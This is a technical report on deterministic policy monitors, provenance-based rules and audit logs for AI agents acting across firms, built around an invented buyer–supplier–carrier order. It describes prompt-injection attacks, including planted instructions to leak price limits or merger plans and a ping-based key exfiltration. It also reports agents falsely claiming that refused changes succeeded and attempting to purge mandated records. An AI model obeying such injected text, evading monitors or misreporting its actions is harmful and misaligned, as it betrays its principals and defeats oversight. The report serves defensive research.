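# Formal policies, logs and attribution for trust and accountability among autonomous AI agents

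## Why agents with different owners need rules a machine can check

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might search a database, send a message, place an order or make a payment. Each request to do something outside the model is a tool call. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The trace is the ordered record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, results and approvals. The log is whatever someone stores to rebuild that trace later.

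Companies already let agents bargain for them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, reports that Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits and that HappyRobot's agents settle freight rates for DHL, Ryder and Flexport. The other side of those deals is still mostly human. Payment services also exist for deals with agents on both sides, including one that Mastercard launched in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026).

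When two firms deal through agents, neither can inspect the design, settings or running state of the other's agent, and each firm's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary. Reid and colleagues call this cross-organisational opacity. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs of agents that held separate documents, credentials and instructions, across 488 scenarios ranging from legal work to contract negotiation. No agent in any trace went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents lost or changed price ceilings and approval requirements when handing tasks to one another, and the parties' records of the same deal did not always agree. The tagging was largely automated, and the findings cover which failures occur, not how often. Verification happened where the set-up forced it, for instance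 through an automatic comparison that returned a failure when two results differed.

This report therefore follows an approach in which a monitor, a program outside the agent, checks each action against a policy before the action runs. A policy is a set of rules in a formal language that define which actions are permitted, forbidden or required.

### An order with three owners

The following invented example recurs throughout. A buyer, a supplier and a carrier each have an agent. The buyer orders 90 units at 10 each, for a total of 900, and delivery costs another 80, so the deal commits 980 of a budget of 1,000. Four rules govern the deal.

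| Rule | Content | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The buyer's total commitments stay at or below 1,000. | The commitments so far and the amount now proposed |
| R2 | The buyer pays for goods only after an inspection record signed by the inspector. | Whether the record exists and whose signature it carries |
| R3 | No message goes outside if its history contains both untrusted text and confidential data. | Which earlier events may have influenced the message, and how they are labelled |
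| R4 | A new delivery date takes effect only when all three firms confirm the same text. | The three confirmations and the exact wording of each |

Suppose the carrier's agent asks for a surcharge of 60 and the buyer's agent makes a tool call to accept it. The monitor adds 60 to the 980 the buyer has already promised, gets 1,040 and refuses the call. It would allow a surcharge of 15, which brings the total to 995. It would then refuse a second surcharge of 15, which would bring the total to 1,010, even if the two requests were identical. A cap on each payment could not enforce this rule, because the decision depends on the total the buyer has already promised.

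R2 and R4 address failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed. In one negotiation, a specialist agent reported "Approved and filed", but the agent leading its side found no approval record where it should have been. Under R2, such a report has no effect without the signed record. R4 requires the firms to confirm one text because separately kept records come to differ. R4 is a narrow remedy, though, because two firms can give different operational meanings to a field labelled "deadline", as Reid and colleagues note, and three identical confirmations would not reveal the difference.

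### What a written instruction can and cannot do

The easiest way to apply these rules is to write them into each agent's prompt, which helps, sometimes a great deal. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks each, in which the obvious way to do what the user asked would break company policy. In one, the user asks the agent to share a whole onboarding folder with a new engineer, but the folder happens to contain a document restricted to human resources. Without the policy in the prompt, the models broke it in 286 of 300 cases (95.3%). With the general rules in the prompt, they broke it in 122 of 300 (40.7%), ranging from 15 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 51 of 60 for the small GPT-5.4 nano.

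Some of the remaining violations occurred because the prompt included the rules but not the facts needed to apply them, such as which file was restricted or which contact had left the company. A monitor with no more information than the model would have the same problem, which is why the table above has a third column.

Newer models seldom directly break an explicit prohibition. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models on 41 business tasks in a simulated company. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, but only 13 were classed as actions forbidden by a policy the model had read. Almost all of those 13 were attempts to purge records that the company had to keep. The low count makes the models look somewhat more compliant than they are, because only some of the tasks stated such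 a policy and the benchmark counts disclosures of sensitive data separately (249 runs). It is still evidence in favour of instructions. The purges failed, however, because a gateway between the agents and the company's systems blocked every attempted change.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes the distinction in terms of probability. A prompt changes how likely an agent is to take each possible next action, which makes harmful sequences of actions rarer. If the agent proposes a forbidden action anyway, the prompt cannot stop it. That may be tolerable for a budget overrun of 40, but a lower chance of a breach is weak assurance when a payment is irreversible or when a counterparty cannot know what the prompt contains.

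Another weakness of instructions is that they reach the model as text, like everything else it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, a supplier's document can contain a sentence telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send internal data to an outside address, and the agent may treat that sentence as a command. Agents can also disregard messages from other agents. In one of the software-release tasks of Shekkizhar and colleagues, the security agent flagged a malicious package as blocked, but the release agent shipped the code anyway.

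### Permitted tools, forbidden sequences

If a list of permitted tools leaves out email, the agent cannot send email, whatever instructions appear in its prompt or in a planted document. But the list applies the same way regardless of what the agent did earlier.

Take R3 and the buyer's agent, which may read documents and may write to the other firms:

1. The agent opens a delivery note from the supplier. The text comes from outside, so it is untrusted, and it contains a planted instruction to send the buyer's price limits to an unknown address.
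2. The agent opens the buyer's confidential price file.
3. The agent calls the email tool with the unknown address as recipient.

Every tool here is on the list, but using them in this combination violates the policy. A monitor that tracks the earlier steps can block step 3. The example follows one in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), whose method tracks the provenance of each action, meaning the earlier events that may have influenced it. The same email would be harmless if it depended only on a public document. The monitor can block this one because the untrusted text and the confidential file both came before it and may have influenced it. The monitor doesn't need to determine whether the model obeyed the planted sentence.

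This kind of breach can happen without an attacker. In one of Wu and Gong's tasks, a user asks for an overview document that partners may see, then for an internal quarterly report, and finally for a combined summary to send to an outside partner. The agent is allowed to read both documents, and the violation occurs only when it sends the summary. R3 would not catch this, because it applies only when untrusted text is involved as well as confidential data. R3 covers one kind of leak caused by manipulation, so a firm that wants general secrecy needs another rule as well.

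Kaptein and colleagues treat a policy as a function π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s* the action it proposes and Σ the state shared across agents, such as who has seen which data. The function gives the probability that the action violates the policy, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules. An access list is the special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. R1 and R3 need *P*, and R4 needs Σ because the other two firms' confirmations don't appear in the buyer's own trace.

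Lists can also fail on a single action if an entry allows more than its author realised. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how a prompt hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and put them into the address it pinged. Looking up that address would then send the keys to an attacker.

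Tightening the list until nothing leaks could mean forbidding all outside email, but then the buyer's agent couldn't talk to the carrier. Asking a person to approve every consequential action keeps the agent useful for a while, but a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can review carefully.

### Why the rule should be deterministic when the agent is not

An agent given the same task twice may take different steps. Even models configured for deterministic behaviour can vary between runs, according to research collected in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026). The rule that checks an agent can still be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Under R1, for example, anyone with the figures 980 and 60 will get 1,040 and a refusal. Kaptein and colleagues require every policy to be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce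 a decision from the recorded inputs. Otherwise, an auditor who got a different verdict on a second run could not tell whether the monitor was faulty, someone had altered the record, or the policy itself had varied.

Being able to recheck a decision matters more between separate owners than inside one firm. If the carrier whose surcharge was refused can redo the calculation, it does not have to trust the buyer's language model or good faith. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents from different organisations, uses a similar idea. The organisation that owns the data makes each access decision in code, so neither side has to trust the other's model. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a trust score passed between companies on its own is worse than no score if the recipient naively believes it, since the recipient cannot assess the basis for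 it. The drawback of rechecking is that the carrier must see the buyer's commitments and budget to recompute R1, and the buyer may prefer to keep these private.

A second language model could act as judge instead. It would read rules written in plain English and might handle cases that no rule-writer foresaw. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a strong model judge each of 774 runs eight times on identical input, and all eight verdicts agreed in 705 of them (91.1%). That is consistent enough for a study of average behaviour, but in a dispute over one payment it gives the losing side a reason to ask for another try. Consistency also seems to depend on the rule. In contract review, *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that repeated calls could give different decisions even with the model's randomness setting at zero, mostly where the policy or the clause was ambiguous.

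A judge can also give the same verdict every time and still respond to the wrong thing. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a model called the same trace safe three times out of three, then called it unsafe when the policy was reworded with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not", that left its meaning unchanged. Optimising against a judge makes the problem worse. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to draw out policy violations from agents, with a language-model judge supplying part of the reward. During training, the judge's count of unconfirmed changes to data rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check for the same violation verified none of them. An agent under pressure to get its payments past a judge could plausibly find similar gaps.

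A deterministic rule can still be wrong. Wu and Gong built a deterministic checker and gave it the organisational facts that the models had lacked. It blocked 267 of 304 violating runs and missed 37. They traced 24 of the misses to edge cases that the rules did not cover. Those misses will recur on every rerun until someone changes the rules. The repetition prolongs any harm, but it also makes the misses much easier to find and fix than an occasional lapse of judgement. Some requirements, such as "Do not take harmful actions", cannot yet be stated exactly enough for a program to check.

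### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Finding out afterwards what happened takes more than a monitor that blocks bad actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company agent that looks up customer records, then writes and sends an email for an employee. A day later the recipient complains that the email contained details that should never have been in it. Someone now has to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

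They separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system kept to its policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. A firm with excellent auditors can therefore still lack accountability if its agents left no usable evidence.

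An agent's own account is not reliable evidence of what it did. Sadon and colleagues found that the most common violation was making false claims about actions or records, which happened in 290 runs. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the agent then told a customer or colleague that the change had gone through. A satisfactory outcome does not prove that the agents behaved well either. In one settlement that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, both parties filed the same $24,000 figure and passed all ten checks on the outcome, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential details about the cause of the incident.

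Suppose the buyer's commitments in the three-firm order are found to total 1,040. The auditor needs the sequence of commitments, the monitor's decision on each, and a link from the surcharge to the agent that accepted it and to that agent's principal. If the log records that the buyer's agent accepted a surcharge but omits the amount, the auditor cannot rerun R1 on that step, however many other events the log contains.

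## Writing a rule that a program can decide

To rerun R1, an auditor needs the figures and an unambiguous statement of the rule. Whoever writes the rule first has to decide whether it should use the proposed action alone, the history of the run, or only those earlier events that may have influenced the action.

### One action, a history or provenance

A program can check the rule "No single payment above 500" from the proposed action alone. Such a rule takes little compute to check and is easy to explain to a counterparty, but it cannot enforce a limit on a total, such as R1.

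A rule that depends on earlier actions needs a monitor with memory, though often very little. A standard example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The first file read moves it to the second state, where it blocks every send. For R1, the monitor needs to store only one number, the total committed so far. Kaptein and colleagues expect that for most practical rules the monitor can update a few values after each step, such as the number of steps or whether a person has given approval, without rereading the whole trace.

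For R3, a plain history rule forbids too much. Once the buyer's agent had opened the price file, "no sending after reading" would stop it from confirming a delivery date with the carrier. A provenance rule counts only events that may have influenced the message. How much this helps depends on how the system records influence. FORGE, the monitoring system that Palumbo and colleagues built, treats each output of a language model as dependent on every message in the conversation the model received. The provenance rule therefore helps little when an agent does all its work in one conversation, because everything it writes after opening the price file counts as influenced by the file. The rule helps more when the work is divided, because a shipping agent that never receives anything derived from the price file can write to the carrier freely while another agent negotiates prices.

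In Kaptein and colleagues' policy function, π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), this decision determines which inputs a rule uses. A check that nobody has altered an agent since its registration needs only the agent's identity *A*, so the monitor can run it once, before the task starts. A rule that high-risk agents need human approval for external actions also uses the path *P* and the proposed action *s*. It returns 1 if *s* is external and *P* contains no approval. An information barrier keeps an agent that has seen one side's deal data away from the other side, and also needs the shared state Σ.

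The output can also lie between 0 and 1. One of their example rules scores an external message by the most sensitive data touched so far, so a message sent after opening a level 3 file on a scale of 4 scores 0.75. The monitor then combines the scores of all rules into

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten rules that each return 0.1 give *v* = 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the monitor may block an action even though no single rule gives it a high score. Kaptein and colleagues concede that the scores in their implementation express severity and that nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three in four such messages break the policy. A plain 0 or 1 is much easier to defend in a dispute between firms.

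### R3 as facts and rules

FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a language first developed for querying databases. A Datalog program consists of facts, which describe the situation, and rules, which derive new facts from existing ones.

Suppose the buyer's agent reads the supplier's delivery note (event e1), writes a summary of it (e2), opens the confidential price file (e3) and then calls the email tool with an outside address (e4). Leaving out dependencies that don't affect the result, the monitor has these facts:

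```
UntrustedText(e1).
ConfidentialData(e3).
DependsOn(e2, e1).
DependsOn(e4, e2).
DependsOn(e4, e3).
SendOutside(e4).
```

R3 takes five rules. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and".

```
1  FromUntrusted(x)    :- UntrustedText(x).
2  FromUntrusted(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), FromUntrusted(y).
3  FromConfidential(x) :- ConfidentialData(x).
4  FromConfidential(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), FromConfidential(y).
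5  Deny(x) :- SendOutside(x), FromUntrusted(x), FromConfidential(x).
```

Rules 2 and 4 are recursive, meaning that they use the same kind of fact that they derive. This carries a label along a chain of events of any length. The verdict on the email follows in six lines:

| Line | Derived fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | FromUntrusted(e1) | Rule 1, because the delivery note is untrusted text |
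| 2 | FromUntrusted(e2) | Rule 2, because the summary depends on the note (line 1) |
| 3 | FromUntrusted(e4) | Rule 2, because the email depends on the summary (line 2) |
| 4 | FromConfidential(e3) | Rule 3, because the price file is confidential |
| 5 | FromConfidential(e4) | Rule 4, because the email depends on the price file (line 4) |
| 6 | Deny(e4) | Rule 5, because the email goes outside and lines 3 and 5 hold |

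If the agent had opened a public price list instead, lines 4 and 5 would be missing and no denial would follow.

A policy may also contain permissions. The buyer could add `Allow(x) :- SendOutside(x), AddressInOrder(x)` so that its agent can write to the supplier and the carrier. If the planted instruction named the carrier's address, the monitor would derive both Allow(e4) and Deny(e4), and in FORGE Deny takes precedence. This helps when several people write rules, since a new permission cannot allow what another rule forbids. If the monitor derives neither verdict, it applies the default the operator chose.

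Datalog suits this job because evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives exactly one result. Rules may also use "not", provided that no conclusion depends on its own negation. But Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so a missing fact can cause either a wrong refusal or a wrong approval. If R2 is written as `Deny(x) :- PayForGoods(x), not Inspected(x)` and the inspection record goes missing, the monitor refuses a payment that it should have allowed. Under R3, if someone forgets to label the price file as confidential, the monitor lets the email through. Treating every unlabelled internal file as confidential would therefore be safer for R3, though it would cause some unnecessary refusals.

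Palumbo and colleagues note that the language has no built-in way to express time. To limit offers to three an hour, the rule's author has to handle the timestamps explicitly.

### What a monitor cannot enforce by halting an agent

A rule can be perfectly exact and still be impossible to enforce. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of a monitor that only watches a system's steps and halts the system before a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

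1. Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison with other runs that might have happened.
2. Once a partial run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make it compliant.
3. Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

The rule "The supplier delivers eventually" fails the test because a delivery could still come however long the buyer has waited, so the monitor can never declare a breach. With a deadline, as in "The supplier delivers by 1 June", the rule passes. If that day ends without a delivery, the finite trace up to midnight is enough to show a breach, and a delivery on 3 June does not change that result.

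Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the monitor can prevent the breach. Schneider pointed out that halting a program does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, developed this into a general condition that separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login, but it cannot enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units", because a tick completes the breach and the monitor cannot prevent it.

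A monitor can therefore detect that the supplier missed 1 June, and its record may be important later, but it cannot make the goods arrive. The buyer can enforce a related rule on its own agent, such as "after 1 June, pay nothing to this supplier without a delivery record". Like this rule, R1 to R4 each forbid an agent's action, or keep a change from taking effect, until some condition holds. Monitors that can insert actions of their own as well as stop them can enforce some rules beyond Schneider's limit, but inserting a reminder would not ensure that the supplier delivers the 90 units.

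Secrecy in the strict sense fails the first condition. An email reveals the buyer's price limit if it would have been different under another limit, and a monitor can't determine that from one run. Monitors therefore have to use stricter rules based on provenance, which also block messages that would have read the same whatever the limit was. Schneider observed that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one too, and that the strictest such rule forbids everything.

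### Translating written policy into rules

Most companies keep their rules in English, and few of their compliance staff write Datalog. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use language models for the translation. Their target is Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services in which each rule permits or forbids a kind of request under stated conditions. The pipeline works as follows:

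1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and produces a schema, which lists the actions and data fields that a rule may mention.
2. A language model, the generator, receives the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy documents, and drafts a set of rules.
3. A deterministic critic looks for syntax errors, fields missing from the schema, rules that contradict one another and rules that can never have any effect.
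4. A critic based on another language model compares the rules with the meaning of the original text.
5. The generator revises the draft in response to both critics.

Mondl and colleagues tested the Cedar rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and write electronic medical records. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, so the team used an 88-rule policy from Hong and colleagues, who had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the Cedar rules. Cedar blocked 167 of 300 runs (55.7%) on ordinary tasks in which the hand-coded rules were active and had flagged no violations, and 42 of 49 runs (85.7%) on tasks designed to provoke violations. Some of the Cedar rules came from constraints that Claude Opus 4.7 had copied from Hong and colleagues' program code, not from the policy text. Even so, the Cedar rules clearly cover much more of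 the policy than the 23 hand-coded rules did.

It is much less clear whether agents could finish their tasks under these rules. Mondl and colleagues did not measure this, only how much of the policy the rules enforce. Of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to write to a record, Cedar blocked 85. Across the whole experiment, two rules fired 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before writing, and the other requires the user's confirmation. Both may be accurate translations of the policy, and an agent in a live system could respond to a refusal by asking for the confirmation, which is impossible in a recorded run. But the 85 blocks do not show that the rules can tell a proper write from an improper one, since a monitor that refused every write would have blocked all 86 runs.

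Comments in the published rules also record some translation errors and their corrections. An early rule blocked all urgent orders, although the policy allowed them when the user had asked for urgency. Another listed forbidden reasons for opening a patient's record, so an agent could still open the record by giving an unlisted reason, such as "audit". The corrected rule accepts only "patient care".

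Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so a separate program reads the trace and supplies facts about earlier events. One rule forbids prescribing until the user has confirmed an allergy review. The program counts the review as confirmed when an earlier user message matches a pattern of words such as "checked", "reviewed" or "none", so the Cedar rule, though exact, depends on word matching.

### R2, mistranslated

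The same thing can happen to R2, which lets the buyer pay for goods only after an inspection record signed by the inspector. Suppose a language model translates it as follows, for a monitor that refuses payments by default:

```
Inspected(g) :- MessageFrom(m, supplier), ReportsInspection(m, g).
Allow(p)     :- PayForGoods(p, g), Inspected(g).
```

The second line is fine. The first takes "inspected" from the supplier's own message, where it should have been

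```
Inspected(g) :- InspectionRecord(r, g), SignedBy(r, inspector).
```

The supplier's agent writes that all 90 units have passed inspection, and the monitor allows the payment of 900. The message may even be honest, if the supplier inspected the goods itself. The two versions disagree in two of the four possible situations:

| Supplier reports an inspection | Signed record exists | Mistranslated rule | R2 as intended |
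|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow | Allow |
| Yes | No | **Allow** | Refuse |
| No | Yes | **Refuse** | Allow |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

The monitor worked correctly here. It checked the payment before it went out, and anyone who reruns the check will get the same verdict. But a correct check gives no protection if the rule is wrong, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes verifying that a policy captures what people intended as an open research problem.

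Palumbo and colleagues propose two checks on a translation. Coverage means that every requirement in the text has at least one rule, and faithfulness means that the text supports every rule. The wrong version of R2 passes the coverage check because R2 has a rule. It should fail the faithfulness check, but a hurried reviewer could easily miss the error because the rule and the requirement are both about inspection before payment. The reviewer has to compare them condition by condition to notice that the rule replaces a signed record with a message. Mondl and colleagues make this comparison easier by attaching to each rule a reference to the passage or line of code it came from.

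Testing would probably catch this error sooner. Schneider recommends trying a formal rule on particular scenarios, and one is enough here. If the supplier reports an inspection but no signed record exists, the monitor should refuse. Kaptein and colleagues suggest first running a new policy in a mode that only records its decisions, so that its authors can see what it would have blocked.

### Searching for a counterexample

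Testers can only try the scenarios they think of. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a program search all of them. This is possible because their system, ActGov, reduces each situation to a record with a limited number of fields, each with a limited number of values. A language model drafts the policy, and people write safety assertions, which are statements that must hold whatever the policy permits. A solver called Z3 then looks for a record *r* and a verdict *v* such that

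Domain(*r*) ∧ Policy(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬Assertion(*r*, *v*)

In words, *r* is a possible record, the policy gives it verdict *v*, and that verdict breaks the assertion. If the solver finds such a pair, the policy has a gap and goes back for revision. Zhang and colleagues deploy a policy only after the solver proves that no such pair exists for any assertion.

For R2, the record could have one field for the supplier's report and one for the signed record, and the assertion would be "never allow payment without a signed record". Given the mistranslated rule, the solver would return the second row of the table above. But it would find nothing wrong if the author of the assertion had also taken "inspected" to mean that the supplier had reported an inspection, or if the record had no field for the signature. The proof also doesn't show that the values in the record are correct. In ActGov, a language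 model fills in some fields when the agent runs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and a wrong value can lead a verified policy to the wrong verdict.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the emails and web pages that agents read. They developed the policy on half of the attack cases, with human review, and tested it on the other half. No attack succeeded against any of four models, whereas 3.1% to 6.9% succeeded without a defence. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed 75.5% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 87.8% without ActGov.

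They then moved the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Again no attack succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10.0% of the unattacked tasks, compared with 76.7% without a defence and 60.0% under a policy developed for AgentDyn. This is close to Schneider's extreme case. A policy that refuses nearly everything satisfies every assertion of the form "never allow this", so the solver accepts it despite its false blocks, which are permitted or harmless actions that the monitor stops. To catch these, somebody also has to write down what the policy must allow, for example that a payment within budget goes through once the signed record exists.

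### Facts that are only probably true

A program can verify a signature, but deciding whether a paragraph contains confidential information often takes judgement, and a classifier gives only a probability. A Datalog policy needs true or false, so the usual solution is a threshold. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong. An agent is about to send an outside service text that draws on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 that the first message refers to a protected company and 0.25 that the second does. With a threshold of 0.5, both facts become false and the monitor allows the agent to send the text.

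Their method keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk of a violation that is consistent with them. In the example, the chance that at least one message refers to the company depends on how the two cases overlap:

- If one message refers to the company only when the other does, the chance is 0.45.
- If the two are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59.
- If they never occur together, it is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

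Nobody knows which of these holds, so the monitor has to use 0.70. This exceeds the limit of 0.5 on the whole action, so the monitor blocks the call. Kaptein and colleagues' formula for combining scores would give 0.59, because it multiplies as though the rules were independent.

The difference can be far larger when a leak requires two failures. Suppose the buyer runs every outgoing document through two redaction tools, and each tool missed nothing in 100 test documents. The statistical bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues use puts each tool's failure rate at no more than about 3%, with 95% confidence. Both tools would miss the same secret at most about 0.09% of the time if their failures are independent, but that could rise to 3% if both have trouble with the same unusual format.

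The exact calculation becomes too slow as the number of facts grows, so a faster one replaces it that can overstate the risk but never understate it. The faster calculation is "sound" in the sense that if the calculated risk is within the limit, the true risk is too, provided that the input probabilities are right. Because it sometimes overstates the risk, it also causes some additional false blocks.

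That proviso is hard to meet between firms. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot influence how often the tools fail, either because the tools receive only trusted input or because they are robust to manipulation. But the supplier writes the delivery notes that the buyer's classifier reads, and could reword them until the classifier misses what it should catch. A failure rate measured on ordinary documents would then not predict how often the classifier fails on the supplier's notes. Where possible, the buyer is better off relying on facts that the other side cannot influence through wording, such as the inspector's signature for R2 or the folder in which a file is stored for R3.

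## Checking each action before it runs

Even a correct rule with reliable facts can stop an action only if a monitor applies it before the action runs. FORGE, whose Datalog policies appeared above, holds each tool call until it reaches a verdict on that call.

### From tool call to verdict

Suppose the buyer's agent calls its payment tool to send the supplier 900, which R2 permits only with a signed inspection record. As Palumbo and colleagues describe it, FORGE handles such a call in five steps:

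1. Code wrapped around the agent's tools suspends the call and passes it to the monitor. Similar code around common web-request libraries catches requests that a tool sends directly.
2. The monitor identifies the message that led to the call. It then waits until its record of events includes everything that message depended on.
3. It gathers facts about the action (the tool, the amount, the payee), about the caller (the principal and its roles) and about the earlier events that may have influenced the call.
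4. It evaluates the policy on these facts.
5. It releases the payment, or blocks it and tells the agent why.

Without the wait in step 2, the monitor could allow an email containing the prices because the record didn't yet show that the agent had just opened the price file. In step 3, the monitor itself verifies the caller's credentials, such as a certificate or login token, so an agent can't gain another principal's permissions by claiming to act for it. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds inside the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds measured from the agent's side.

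The reason given in step 5 often lets the agent fix the problem. In one demonstration, a programming agent added a search function that let attackers inject database commands. The code passed the existing tests, and the agent tried to publish it. The monitor blocked the attempt because no security scan had followed the edit. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw. After rewriting the function, the agent scanned the code again and published it. A scan run before the edit would not have satisfied the rule, because the policy counts a scan only if it depends on the edit.

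### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE guarantees that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that two conditions hold:

- **Complete mediation:** the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it has an outside effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts supplied to the policy accurately describe the events, dependencies, actions and identities that it uses.

Complete mediation fails if the agent's code opens a raw network connection, which bypasses both sets of wrappers. It can also fail when the monitor intercepts a call but doesn't identify what the call does. If the buyer's agent can pay through the bank's website with a browser tool, the monitor may register only a button click, but it has to identify a payment of 60 to apply R1.

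Failures of observation are harder to notice. FORGE records a dependency whenever one event may have influenced another, because a missing dependency hides part of the history from the rule, while an unnecessary one causes some needless refusals. The monitor may still decide on an incomplete history when a tool starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages it can't observe. The supplier and the carrier can't see whether either condition holds inside the buyer's system, so FORGE's guarantee gives them less assurance than it gives the buyer.

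### When a refusal helps

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests under long written policies. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each attempted 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times with the monitor and four without. The agents had the written policy in both conditions, so the comparison measures the added effect of enforcing it.

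Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The gains came where the monitor had blocked something:

| Combinations of model and task | Number | Success without monitor | Success with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, at least one action blocked | 33 | 38.6% | 69.7% |
| Airline, nothing blocked | 117 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| Retail, at least one action blocked | 72 | 74.0% | 82.3% |
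| Retail, nothing blocked | 270 | 89.5% | 88.8% |

Many of the blocked calls came from agents that had skipped a step, such as looking up a reservation or getting the customer's confirmation, and an agent can usually recover from that. The monitor blocked at least one call in 199 of the 1,968 monitored runs, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of them. GPT-5.2 gained most on airline tasks, from 63.0% to 77.5%. Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%, probably by chance, since the monitor intervened on only two of its 50 airline tasks.

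These success rates miss some breaches because the benchmark mainly grades the final state of the database. In 17 retail runs without the monitor, agents looked up product information before establishing the customer's identity, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

A second experiment used a drug-safety system in which five specialised GPT-4.1 agents assess whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. The policy allowed queries to the US Food and Drug Administration's label database only after approval in the current session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. They reached the correct answer in every run. With FORGE, the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4 and cost 7.1 cents instead of 5.9, mainly because agents had to register and retry after a refusal.

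The refusal message included the approval tool's name and an instruction to call it repeatedly until it succeeded. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents can follow a required procedure after a refusal, but not that anyone weighed the 40 requests carefully.

### Why two secure policies differ in usefulness

Refusals have much greater downsides when the monitor has to resist planted instructions. In a small test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent read a document falsely claiming that the company's security chief had approved an audit and that the agent must send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a prompt forbidding leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE stopped every attempt in each of three configurations, and the agent still completed a harmless email task each time.

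Checking actions showed much greater drawbacks when Palumbo and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark Zhang and colleagues used for ActGov. They ran a GPT-4o agent through 97 tasks without an attack and 949 with one, and repeated the set five times. All the configurations below also repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, which on its own reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.2% to 14.1%.

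| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool list chosen by a language model for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The information-flow policy comes from an earlier system called FIDES and labels the agent's whole context. Once the context contains untrusted text, the agent may not take any consequential action. If the buyer's agent had read the supplier's delivery note, it could no longer book the carrier, even if the booking used only details from the buyer's own order.

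The provenance policy checks the parts of an action individually. The user must have asked for this kind of action, and the destination must come from the user's request or a trusted record. After reading the delivery note, the agent may therefore still write to the carrier at the address in the order, but not to an address that appears only in the note. This accounts for most of the difference between 33.2% and 62.5%.

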